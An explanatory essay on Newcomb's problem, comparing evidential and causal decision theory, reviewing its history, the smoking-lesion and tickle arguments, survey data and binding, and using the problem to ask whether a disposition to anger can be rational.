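# Newcomb's Problem and Whether Anger Helps or Hinders Rational Choice

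## What is Newcomb's problem, and what is being asked about anger?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. A being that is very good at predicting people's choices has either put money in a box or left it empty, depending on what it predicted the agent would choose. Two principles that most people readily accept lead to opposite answers, and many philosophers think the agents who end up rich made a mistake.

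Anger raises a similar puzzle in ordinary life. People may hesitate to cheat someone with a quick temper, so the temper can be worth having. But when the angry person acts on it, they can lose more than they win back. Whether anger helps or hinders rational choice depends partly on what we call rational, and Newcomb's problem helps show why.

### The two boxes

In the standard version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A being called the Predictor, whose predictions are reliable, has already predicted the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, but not which prediction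 the Predictor made.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, report that he meant it as a test of his own ideas and would have taken one box himself because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Benford had written several papers with Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard the problem in 1963 from Martin David Kruskal, a friend of Newcomb's at Princeton. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), they were at a cocktail party that Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick wrote about the problem in his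 dissertation and then in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", the paper that introduced it to other philosophers.

Accounts differ on the dates. Nozick later dated the paper to 1970, but the volume containing it has a 1969 copyright. Some accounts mention only a March 1974 column in *Scientific American*, but the magazine's *Articles by Martin Gardner Alluded to in "Let the Games Continue"* (2014) also lists one from July 1973. Readers sent many letters in response to the July column. Nozick agreed to read them, and Gardner printed Nozick's response the following March in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

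In the first 148 letters from readers who tried to solve the problem, 89 writers favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four thought that no such Predictor could exist, and five proposed some way of cheating. Isaac Asimov favoured taking both boxes, as "a snap of the finger in the face of the Almighty", though he expected to lose the million. People who write to a magazine about a puzzle are an unusual sample, so the majority for one box should not carry much weight. When Nozick tried the problem on people he knew, his impression was that they split almost evenly and that each side found the other silly.

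In Nozick's original version, both boxes were opaque, and he gave no figure for the Predictor's accuracy, only "enormous confidence" in it. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make one box transparent because that version is easier to explain, and set the accuracy at 90 percent so that they can do calculations. Neither change affects the structure of the problem. Nozick also specified that if the Predictor expects the agent to choose by a coin toss or some other random event, it puts nothing in the box whose contents depend on the prediction. He required high accuracy but not perfection. A perfect Predictor tempts people to suppose that the choice causes the earlier prediction, and Nozick wanted a problem in which it does not.

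### Two principles that disagree

Decision theorists call the value of an outcome to an agent its utility. The expected utility of an act is the utility of each outcome it might have, weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act, and then summed:

EU(act) = P(S₁ if act) × U(act and S₁) + P(S₂ if act) × U(act and S₂) + …

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states of the world, exactly one of which holds. The principle of expected utility is to choose the act with the highest total.

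The dominance principle can be applied without probabilities. One option dominates another if it does better in every state of the world that the choice cannot affect, and the principle is to prefer the dominant option. The restriction to states the choice cannot affect is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His reasoning fails because studying changes his chance of passing.

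Nozick gave a short argument for each answer to Newcomb's problem. The argument for taking only the opaque box is based on expected utility. The Predictor will almost certainly have foreseen the agent's choice, so an agent who takes both boxes will almost certainly get $1,000, and one who takes only the opaque box will almost certainly get $1,000,000. If the Predictor is right 90 percent of the time and utility is measured in dollars, the expected utility is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

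According to the dominance argument, the agent should take both boxes. The million is either already in the opaque box or not, and the agent's choice cannot change that. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, the agent is $1,000 better off taking both.

It helps to see that the payoffs are the same in the two arguments. What changes is how one divides up the states of the world. Schmidtz and Wright redraw the table with columns for whether the Predictor is right:

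| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither row is better in both columns, dominance has nothing to work on, and everything turns on how likely each column is.

Many of Gardner's readers thought the dominance argument failed because one should use dominance only when the state of the world is probabilistically independent of the act, and whether the million is in the box is not independent of what the agent does. Nozick had considered this rule in his original paper and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was one of two people, one of whom died young of an inherited disease. The gene for that disease also produces a leaning towards scholarly work. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because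 choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the man's career has no influence on who his father was. If that is right, dominance can hold even when the act is evidence about the state of the world, so long as the act does not influence it.

Nozick did not think the example settled the question. He wrote in Gardner's column that a clear case settles an unclear one only if one can also explain why the unclear one is less clear, and he asked the same of one-boxers who offered parallel cases of their own. Philosophers have since built evidential decision theory around the one-box answer and causal decision theory around the two-box answer.

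### Acts, dispositions and procedures

Some of the disagreement comes from people applying the word "rational" to different things. They may apply it to an act, meaning a particular choice in particular circumstances. They may also apply it to a disposition, which is a standing tendency to act in a certain way when certain circumstances arise, or to a decision procedure, which is an agent's general method for making choices.

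An act and the disposition behind it can be evaluated differently. Someone who expects to meet the Predictor next year would clearly be sensible to become the sort of person who takes one box, if they can, because the Predictor will then put the million in. A defender of two-boxing can accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists conclude that cultivating the disposition is rational although one-boxing itself is irrational. In *Why one-box?*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a two-boxer goes further, conceding that the best type of agent to be is a one-boxing type and that the best theory to follow from now on is one that recommends taking one box whenever the prediction has not yet been made. These concessions do not imply that a person already standing in front of the boxes should leave $1,000 behind.

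Inferring that an act is rational because the disposition behind it is worth having requires a further premise. Another LessWrong essay, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, identifies it as the assumption that it is rational to act on the dispositions one would wish to have. Someone who accepts this assumption will think one-boxing rational, since the one-boxing disposition is the one to wish for, while someone who rejects it can admire the disposition and still fault the act. The same disagreement arises over whether a desirable disposition to anger makes acting on it rational.

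Procedures are a separate matter, since very different methods can lead to the same choice. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* makes this point in reply to the complaint that the Predictor rewards irrational people. A being could reward only people who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order, and give nothing to those who reach the same option another way. Newcomb's Predictor instead rewards the predicted choice, however the agent arrives at it. A procedure also has to work for more than one problem. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the money evidential decision theorists get from Newcomb's boxes does not vindicate their theory, because the success does not generalize.

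### What anger is

Psychologists commonly describe anger as a response to an injury, an insult or an obstacle. The angry person blames someone else, thinks that person should have acted differently and wants to hit back.

Pfister and Böhm (2008), in *The multiplicity of emotions*, use anger as an example of a mixed emotion, one that can be both unpleasant and pleasant. An angry person sees someone else as hostile and dislikes the situation, but may enjoy feeling strong and putting the other person in his place. Pfister and Böhm also cite a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett of evidence against the view that each emotion, including anger, has its own signature in the face, body or behaviour. The definition above is therefore a working one, good enough to identify the episodes that matter here.

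How one should judge anger's effects depends partly on its source. Integral emotion is caused by the decision at hand, such as anger at an insulting offer that one must accept or refuse. Incidental emotion carries over from something unrelated, as when a manager quarrels at home and is still angry while negotiating salaries. Poker players use "tilt" to mean a temporary departure from one's usual strategy when frustrated, angry or otherwise upset.

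Pfister and Böhm object to treating emotion as an outside force that disturbs an otherwise unemotional process of choice. They prefer to call an emotion rational when its appraisal is appropriate, for instance when a person fears something that really is dangerous. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't settle whether anger helps people choose well, because someone can be right to feel wronged and still lose by acting on the feeling. Their proposal about what emotions are for is more relevant to that question. They list anger, guilt and love among the emotions that serve commitment, keeping people to their decisions in social and moral matters. This classifies anger by its function, but other evidence would be needed to show that anger performs that function well.

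### From the boxes to the temper

A made-up case shows how it might. Suppose that suppliers can cheat a shopkeeper of $100 on any delivery, and that recovering the $100 costs $300, so fighting back loses a further $200. A placid shopkeeper never fights back. Suppliers cheat her on half her deliveries, and she loses $50 per delivery on average. Her hot-tempered neighbour always fights back, which leaves him $300 down each time he is cheated. But because suppliers know about his temper, they cheat him on only one delivery in twenty, and he loses $15 per delivery on average. That is $35 less than she loses, even though he loses money every time he fights back. The result depends on how well his temper deters suppliers. If they cheated him on one delivery in five, he would lose $60 on average and would do better to be placid.

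The suppliers play roughly the Predictor's role, since they forecast what the shopkeeper will do and treat him accordingly before he acts. An honest delivery corresponds to the million, and the $200 he loses by fighting corresponds to the $1,000 that a one-boxer gives up. The comparison dates back to at least 2011, when Broadview Press' *The Paradox of Deterrence* told the story of Newcomb's boxes under that heading, with a computer as the Predictor.

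Retaliation is, however, harder to defend than one-boxing in one respect. A one-boxer chooses without knowing what is in the opaque box, whereas a shopkeeper deciding whether to retaliate already knows that a supplier has cheated him. This is like looking into the box and finding it empty. Schmidtz and Wright say they would take one box if they could not rule out that their choice influenced the prediction, but would take both once they could see inside.

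In another respect, the shopkeeper's case is easier than Newcomb's problem. Suppliers talk, so making a scene today may cause future suppliers to be honest, whereas the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem has no causal effect on the prediction. If the scene does deter cheating, it may recover its cost, and then there is no paradox. The puzzle is sharpest when nobody who might cheat the shopkeeper later will ever hear what he did. He may also enjoy the fight enough for it to be worth $200 to him, in which case he loses money but not utility.

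People often confuse two questions about anger. The first is whether people disposed to anger do better over all their dealings than people who aren't, once the wrongs they escape are weighed against what they lose in fights. The second is whether anger makes people choose badly while they are angry, by misreading the situation, taking worse risks or bargaining worse than they would if calm. A temper could deter cheats very well and still leave its owner a poor judge of who had cheated him. It could also deter nobody, because nobody knew about it, without impairing his judgement.

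Incidental anger can affect a decision that has nothing to do with its cause. It also fails as a threat, because a threat works only if the punishment depends on the wrongdoing. A shopkeeper who shouts at an honest supplier because he has had a bad morning gives his suppliers no reason to be honest.

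## Should one take one box or both?

The hot-tempered shopkeeper does better overall than the placid one, but he loses $200 every time he fights. Whether fighting is ever rational for him depends on what makes an act rational. Decision theorists have debated that question mostly through Newcomb's problem, where the agent has no grudge to settle and no reputation to protect. Their two leading theories use nearly the same formula but with different probabilities.

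### The two formulas

Richard Jeffrey developed evidential decision theory (EDT) in *The Logic of Decision*. An evidential decision theorist weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the act:

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × U(A and S₂)

The bar means "given". P(S₁ | A) is the probability the agent assigns to S₁ given that she does A, so her act counts as evidence about the world. The best act is the one she would be happiest to learn she was going to perform.

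In causal decision theory (CDT), the probabilities stay the same whichever act the agent is considering:

C(A) = P(S₁) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂) × U(A and S₂)

This makes sense only if the act cannot affect whether S₁ or S₂ holds. The philosopher David Lewis took them to be complete hypotheses about what depends causally on what. For Newcomb's problem, it is enough to distinguish a full opaque box from an empty one.

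Suppose the Predictor is right 99 percent of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. The evidential values are then:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

For the causal values, let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the opaque box:

C(one box) = p × $1,000,000

C(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

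Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. An agent who is 99 percent sure that the opaque box is full expects $990,000 from taking one box and $991,000 from taking both. If she is 99 percent sure that it is empty, she expects $10,000 and $11,000. Nozick illustrated this by imagining a friend who sits on the far side of the boxes and can see into the open back of the opaque one. The friend is not allowed to speak, but the agent knows he hopes she will take both, whether he sees a million dollars or nothing.

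The two theorists need not disagree about any fact. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that a causal decision theorist accepts that taking one box is evidence that it contains $1 million. She can even take both boxes expecting to go home with about $11,000. She doesn't think this evidence gives her a reason to give up the $1,000 in the other box.

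How good does the Predictor have to be before the theories conflict? If R is its accuracy, one-boxing has the higher evidential value when

R × $1,000,000 > (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. A Predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. The figure depends on the ratio of the prizes, and if the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the transparent one, the threshold would be 55 percent. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the Predictor were right only 60 percent of the time, but at that accuracy the evidential formula gives $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both. The statistician Radford Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do. In any case, Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, observes that anyone who accepts EDT should take one box at such modest accuracies too. An evidentialist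 who feels that 60 percent is too low needs a reason that the formula does not supply.

### A gene for a habit and a disease

Nozick's example of a would-be academic who feared that a taste for scholarship meant he had a fatal gene was the first of several medical cases that philosophers have used against EDT. The one they discuss most is about smoking. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that it is correlated with lung cancer only because one gene (a lesion, in most versions) tends to cause both. Susan enjoys smoking and would rather smoke, whether or not she is going to get cancer. Should she smoke?

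Some invented figures show the difficulty. Let smoking be worth 1 to her and cancer cost her 100, and suppose that 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers get the disease. Then:

V(smoke) = 1 − 0.8 × 100 = −79

V(abstain) = −0.2 × 100 = −20

The evidential formula implies that Susan should give up smoking, even though quitting won't improve her health. The causal formula implies that she should smoke, because her chance of cancer is the same either way and smoking adds 1 to her utility. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, agrees that she should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees. Since the evidential calculation has the same form in Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist has to explain why it gives the wrong answer for Susan but the right one for the boxes.

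The usual explanation is the "tickle" defence. The gene presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. If so, Susan can notice this wish, or "tickle", before she decides, and the wish is already evidence that she has the gene. Suppose that 80 percent of people with the craving get cancer, whether or not they smoke. Once Susan knows she has the craving, her evidential values are 1 − 80 for smoking and −80 for abstaining, so she smokes. Smoking and cancer are correlated in the whole population, but not among people who know they have the craving.

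Neal suspects this is too clever. Most people approve of smoking as soon as they hear the story, presumably because they see that smoking does not cause the cancer, and he wonders whether the tickle defence was an afterthought meant to avoid appealing to causation. He also describes a version without the tickle, in which everyone craves cigarettes equally, everyone knows that the link with cancer is not causal, and the lesion affects only which decision rule people follow. Those who have it tend to reason like causal decision theorists, so they smoke. Susan can no longer learn anything about the lesion from her craving, and her decision is the first evidence she gets. It seems an evidentialist would have to tell her to abstain.

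Ahmed and the philosopher Ellery Eells both considered this possibility and rejected it. Ahmed argued that a lesion that really caused smoking would also do so among people who had never heard of the correlation. The two theories give these people the same advice, so the lesion could not make them smoke by affecting which theory they follow. Neal answers by stipulating that everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells argued that a rational person would use the correct rule with or without the lesion, and Neal replies that careful people have disagreed for decades about which rule that is. Neal's replies seem to show that the case is possible, though he admits it is implausible. But the stranger the case, the less anyone's intuition about it should count, and an evidentialist's advice to this Susan to abstain is not obviously absurd, though the same advice to the original Susan would be.

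### Deliberating until the correlation disappears

The tickle defence may undermine the evidentialist case for one-boxing. If noticing one's own inclination can break the evidential link between smoking and cancer, it might also break the link between one-boxing and the million, and an evidentialist would then take both boxes. Eells and Jeffrey welcomed this result. Eells argued that whatever lets the Predictor foresee a rational person's choice must work through her beliefs and desires. She can know these by reflection, and once she does, her act gives her no further evidence about the box. He called this knowledge a "metatickle".

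The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked whether someone could actually reach that state by thinking. In his model the agent starts out unsure what she will do and grows more confident of whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. What matters is the gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing:

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × gap − $1,000

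The gap is 0.98 with a 99 percent Predictor, and the two acts tie when it is 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks to nothing as the agent approaches certainty about either act, since by then she knows her own mind. An undecided agent sees a large gap and begins to lean towards one box. As she leans, the gap shrinks until it reaches 0.001, where she has no reason to move. If she leaned any further, two-boxing would look slightly better and she would lean back. She therefore ends up almost sure of taking one box, but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms put it. Only an agent who starts out nearly sure of two-boxing becomes certain of it.

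Huttegger thinks that this agent stops too soon. Two acts can tie while she still has something to learn about her own inclinations, and he sees no reason for a sophisticated agent to stop deliberating at a tie. In his model, the two conditional probabilities keep moving towards each other throughout deliberation, whatever she currently expects to do. She may lean towards one box at first, but once the gap between the probabilities falls below 0.001, she begins to favour taking both and becomes certain that she will. This happens from almost any starting point, so an evidential decision theorist who deliberates this way makes the same choice as a causal one.

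Huttegger does not claim that everyone can deliberate like this. The gap may stay open if the agent believes the Predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. He says such an agent does not see herself as acting "with integrity", because she thinks something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule is influencing her choice. Lewis had already conceded that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should have advice for the rest of us. Huttegger replies that one should compare the best versions of two theories, used by people able to use them.

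That is a fair way to compare theories, but it leaves out much of what made Newcomb's problem puzzling. If a Predictor is right 99 percent of the time about people who had as long as they liked to reflect, it has presumably picked up something that their reflection missed. With the standard prizes, the evidential formula favours one box if the correlation that survives reflection exceeds just a tenth of a percentage point. Neal goes further and counts a Newcomb problem as genuine only if nothing the agent knows, including how her own deliberations are going, should change her confidence in the Predictor. Where that condition holds, the agent has no useful tickle to notice, and the evidentialist has to defend one-boxing itself.

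### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The simplest defence of taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. With a 99 percent Predictor, they get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene quotes a principle from Christopher Meacham that supports this argument: if we expect agents who use one theory to be generally richer than agents who use another, that is a prima facie reason to prefer the first theory.

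Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard causal reply, which Lewis later adopted. They argue that irrational people predictably do well because the Predictor has arranged to reward those it expects to choose irrationally. A two-boxer was never offered the million. Her opaque box was empty, so taking both boxes got her $1,000, while taking only that box would have got her nothing.

James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, tells a version of the story that makes this reply easier to accept. A rich psychologist stops you on Monday on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. He explains that on Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he predicted that you would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. Your balance is already fixed, so refusing the $1,000 will not raise it, though refusing would be a good sign that the million is there.

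Joyce distinguishes how good it would be to learn that you will perform an act from how good the act is as a choice. His two-boxer would be delighted to learn that she was about to refuse the money, and before Friday she would gladly have bound herself to refuse it. On Monday, though, she thinks that only what her act can cause should count. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* later tested Joyce's distinction experimentally.

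Neither side's argument is likely to persuade the other. Two-boxers who say the Predictor rewards irrational people are assuming that two-boxing is rational, which is the point in dispute. But the one-boxers' taunt compares people who mostly faced full boxes with people who mostly faced empty ones. Among people whose boxes had the same contents, two-boxers always end up $1,000 ahead.

Greene objects that the evidentialist's success does not generalize. Suppose both boxes are transparent. An evidential decision theorist who sees the million learns nothing more from her choice about what the boxes contain, so she takes both. The Predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty. Evidential and causal decision theorists now both tend to end up poor, while someone who would leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million tends to end up rich. The argument that causal decision theorists choose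 badly because they end up poorer therefore applies to evidential decision theorists too.

Greene traces the dispute to what an experimenter chooses to vary. If one varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always brings in $1,000 more. If one varies the decision theory a person follows and lets the Predictor respond to it, a theory that leads people to take one box brings in far more money. Greene thinks that people who would take one box even when both are transparent are running the second experiment in their heads. An evidentialist who takes one box only when that box is opaque instead compares average winnings without controlling for the prediction, which establishes a correlation but not an effect.

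The shopkeeper's choice after a supplier has cheated him resembles the transparent version. If nobody else will ever hear of it, evidential and causal decision theorists would both let the matter drop, because fighting back neither causes nor indicates anything that would repay the $200. Anyone who calls the costly fight rational therefore has to assess something other than the act, such as the shopkeeper's disposition or, as in functional decision theory, his decision procedure.

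### Is the problem well posed?

Some philosophers think the argument has gone on so long because there is no definite problem. J. L. Mackie concluded that no conceivable situation fits everything people naturally take the story to specify. Isaac Levi complained that "highly accurate" is ambiguous. Suppose that 99 percent of people take both boxes and the Predictor always predicts two-boxing. It is right 99 percent of the time but wrong about every one-boxer, so taking one box is no evidence that the opaque box holds a million. Wolpert and Benford argue that the two sides are playing different games, one in which the prediction is correlated with the actual choice and one in which the two are statistically independent.

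Neal answers the last two complaints. Levi's disappears if we stipulate that the Predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, as most people already assume. Neal replies to Wolpert and Benford that a game in which the prediction is independent of the choice leaves out the Predictor's skill, which is essential to Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists don't need that game, since they can accept that the prediction and the choice are correlated and still deny that one influences the other.

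Mackie's complaint is harder to answer, because answering it requires an actual mechanism. José Luis Bermúdez turned it into a challenge to describe a case fully and explain convincingly how a rational person could come to have the beliefs the problem requires. Even Ahmed, who thinks one should take one box, calls the situation science-fictional. Neal's August 2026 paper attempts to meet Bermúdez's challenge using only ordinary statistics.

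### A Predictor that someone could build

Neal's Predictor sorts people into categories using facts such as their birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Groups of people differ on average in almost every habit, so they almost certainly differ in how often they take one box. In one of his examples, group A is 80 percent of the population, and 5 percent of its members take one box. Group B is the other 20 percent, and 55 percent of its members take one box. If the Predictor always goes with the majority in a person's group, it is correct for about 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, it predicts one-boxing for everyone in group B and for a random 13.9 percent of group A. It is then correct for about 77 percent of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

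Neal's experimenters would have to deceive volunteers to collect the data, because people's answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what they would do with real money in front of them. The experimenters tell volunteers that a Predictor of a certain accuracy has already examined them, perhaps bribing witnesses to vouch for it, and watch what they choose. If the data do not support the claimed accuracy, the experimenters try again with a lower figure until the data support it. They can then run the real experiment, in which what they tell people about the Predictor's accuracy is true.

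There is some evidence that this could work. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky offered 40 people a small-stakes Newcomb problem after several dozen other questions, and told them that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. There was no such program, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule in the data that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. As Neal notes, they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people, so the true figures would probably be lower, though they could be much lower and still exceed 50.05 percent.

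The subtler requirement is that each participant should think the Predictor's accuracy applies to her in particular. If she knows her category and how the Predictor treats it, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice, and under both theories she should take the $1,000. Neal finds this flaw in a story by Christopher Viger and colleagues in which the oracle asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that her opaque box is empty. Neal shows that a participant who doesn't know her category, or knows nothing that sets it apart from the others, should trust the Predictor exactly as much as its overall record warrants.

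In between, her confidence may shift a little. In one of Neal's calculations, a participant who knows that she belongs to a category containing a fifth of the population should be about 63 percent confident in a Predictor whose overall accuracy is 70 percent. This departs from the strict conditions of the problem, but 63 percent is still well above the evidential threshold. Private knowledge is the greatest threat to her confidence, because a participant who has just thought of what seems an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes may doubt that the Predictor anticipated it. Neal concedes that nobody is likely to settle the empirical question of whether anyone could fully satisfy the conditions in practice. But his argument requires only that we can imagine satisfying them without demons or aliens, and he has shown that we can.

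His figures also answer the taunt about riches. Average winnings in the two-group example come out roughly as follows:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | $770,000 |
| Two-boxers | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | $231,000 |

Within each group, two-boxers are $1,000 richer than one-boxers. One-boxers are still far richer overall because most of them belong to group B, where everybody gets the million, while most two-boxers belong to group A, where few people do. Taking one box does not move anyone from group A to group B.

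Neal makes the same point with what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem. The Predictor makes a single prediction for a whole population, such as all the adults in Toronto, and fills everybody's opaque box if the majority are one-boxers. Participants learn that 80 percent of the population choose the same way, but not which way. Someone who has no other information and thinks of herself as typical should be 80 percent confident that most people choose as she does. For her, the evidential value of taking one box is $800,000 and that of taking both is $201,000. But either everyone in Toronto gets the million or nobody does, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, even though they expected less money.

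An evidentialist could revive the taunt by comparing cities. If one-boxers were the majority in half the cities and two-boxers in the other half, one-boxers would average $800,000 overall and two-boxers $201,000. But it is hard to see why a resident of one city should care about these averages.

Neal then applies this reasoning to the standard problem. He argues that in any realistic case, many things could link a person's choice to the prediction, such as her religion, her relatives or the books in the local library, and she has only a vague idea which of them matter. If she knew how the link worked, she would see that taking both boxes was better, just as Susan can see that she may as well smoke. Since this is true of every possible link, Neal concludes that she should take both boxes even if she doesn't know which link is real. He suspects that people fail to see this because there are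 too many possibilities to picture, whereas Susan has only two to consider.

Neal reaches the opposite verdict for a nearly perfect Predictor. In his view, a Predictor could be that accurate only by simulating each participant's thoughts, which nobody has the technology to do. On a functionalist view of consciousness, anything that duplicates the workings of a mind has the same experiences, so the simulated person would be conscious and could not tell that she was not the real one. A simulated person's choice does cause the Predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal therefore argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box in this case, because she might be the simulation. If he is right, even CDT gives no single answer to "one box or both?", because the answer depends on how the Predictor works.

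### What a one-boxer can say in reply

A one-boxer should resist the argument from known links to unknown ones. John Pollock gave a simple version of it. Suppose the Predictor bases its prediction on a gene that has a one-box variant and a two-box variant. After the boxes are filled, you unexpectedly get the chance to pay $500 for a test that shows which variant you have. Whatever the result, you would then take both boxes. So you might as well take both now and save the $500.

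Ahmed replies that you face a different problem after the test than before it, because your choice is evidence about what is in the box only before the test. Anyone who thinks such evidence is relevant to a choice should expect the rational act to change when the evidence does. Someone who insists that it cannot change is assuming that evidence matters only when it reflects a causal influence, which evidential decision theorists deny.

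This is probably the best reply a one-boxer has, and it works as a defence. It also applies to the table of winnings. A one-boxer can agree that two-boxers do better within each group, but point out that she doesn't know which group she is in. Her own choice is her best evidence about that, and all the evidence indicates that people who choose as she does usually get the million. The two-boxer accepts that forecast too, and would bet on it.

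But suppose that being willing to buy Pollock's test is as good a sign of the one-box variant as taking one box is, and that the Predictor is 99 percent accurate. Then buying the test and taking both boxes has an evidential value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 − $500, or $990,500, against $990,000 for taking one box without it. The evidentialist would pay $500 for information that makes no difference to what she does next, in order to feel entitled to the other $1,000. Neal, who raises the same difficulty about a test for the smoking lesion, finds this clearly irrational. Ahmed can answer that the test does change what the evidentialist's act is evidence of, so it is not useless by her standards. Still, most people would want a better reason than that for spending $500. When the Predictor goes by categories, the case for taking both boxes looks stronger, although it doesn't show that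 the evidentialist contradicts herself.

### How opinion divides

Philosophers lean the same way, but not by much. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 39 percent of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31 percent favoured one box, and 31 percent gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Respondents could endorse more than one answer. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know enough about the problem to answer it.

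Specialists are much less evenly split. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73 percent of the 48 decision theorists surveyed favor taking both boxes and 21 percent favor taking one. Studying the arguments may have persuaded them, or people who already find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to take up decision theory, but a sample of 48 cannot show which explanation is right.

Most people without training in philosophy have taken one box in experiments, including 17 of the 19 participants in a 1979 study and 65 percent of Shafir and Tversky's 40. But some of them may have thought their choice could influence the earlier prediction, which is not a reason an evidential decision theorist would give. The first study in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* also found a majority for one box. The second took more care to rule out backward causation, and a majority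 took both. These two-boxers chose as a causal decision theorist would, but they did not draw Joyce's distinction between welcome news and a good choice, and apparently did not wish to learn that they had taken only one.

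## Can a disposition be worth having if the acts it produces are not?

One-boxers and two-boxers agree that someone who expects to meet the Predictor should make sure beforehand, if she can, that she will take only the opaque box. If the Predictor is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxers win $979,000 more on average than two-boxers, so making sure is worth up to that much to her, even by the causal formula.

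### Binding

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) calls this kind of arrangement binding. An agent who binds herself to a plan gives up the chance to reconsider it later.

They illustrate the difference this makes with a story about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve decides whether to take each one in turn, speeding up so that she finishes within an hour. She likes apple, but above all she wants to stay in the Garden, and she will have to leave if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking one more piece always gives her more apple, and it can never turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So if her choice about one piece has no influence on her choices about the others, she should take each piece as it comes, and she loses the Garden.

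Eve might resolve at the outset to take a million pieces and stop. Arntzenius and colleagues think this would not help, because at the next piece she would be free to drop the plan and have a good reason to. Binding herself to the plan would help, since she would then have no decision to make about piece 1,000,001. Unlike Ulysses, who needed the mast because he expected the Sirens to distort what he wanted, Eve wants the same things throughout and makes no mistake at any step. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people like her suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) objects that leading people to disaster can count against a decision rule, even if the rule does so only when they cannot bind themselves.

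When the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of his one-boxers were evidentialists. Many agreed, after some discussion, that they would take one box even if both were transparent, because committing themselves to one box would make the million likely. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that ideally rational agents might bind themselves in this way if they knew about the boxes beforehand. But a bound agent made her decision earlier and now carries it out like an automaton, without deciding again. A two-boxer can therefore welcome binding and still deny that anyone facing the boxes could rationally decide to take only one.

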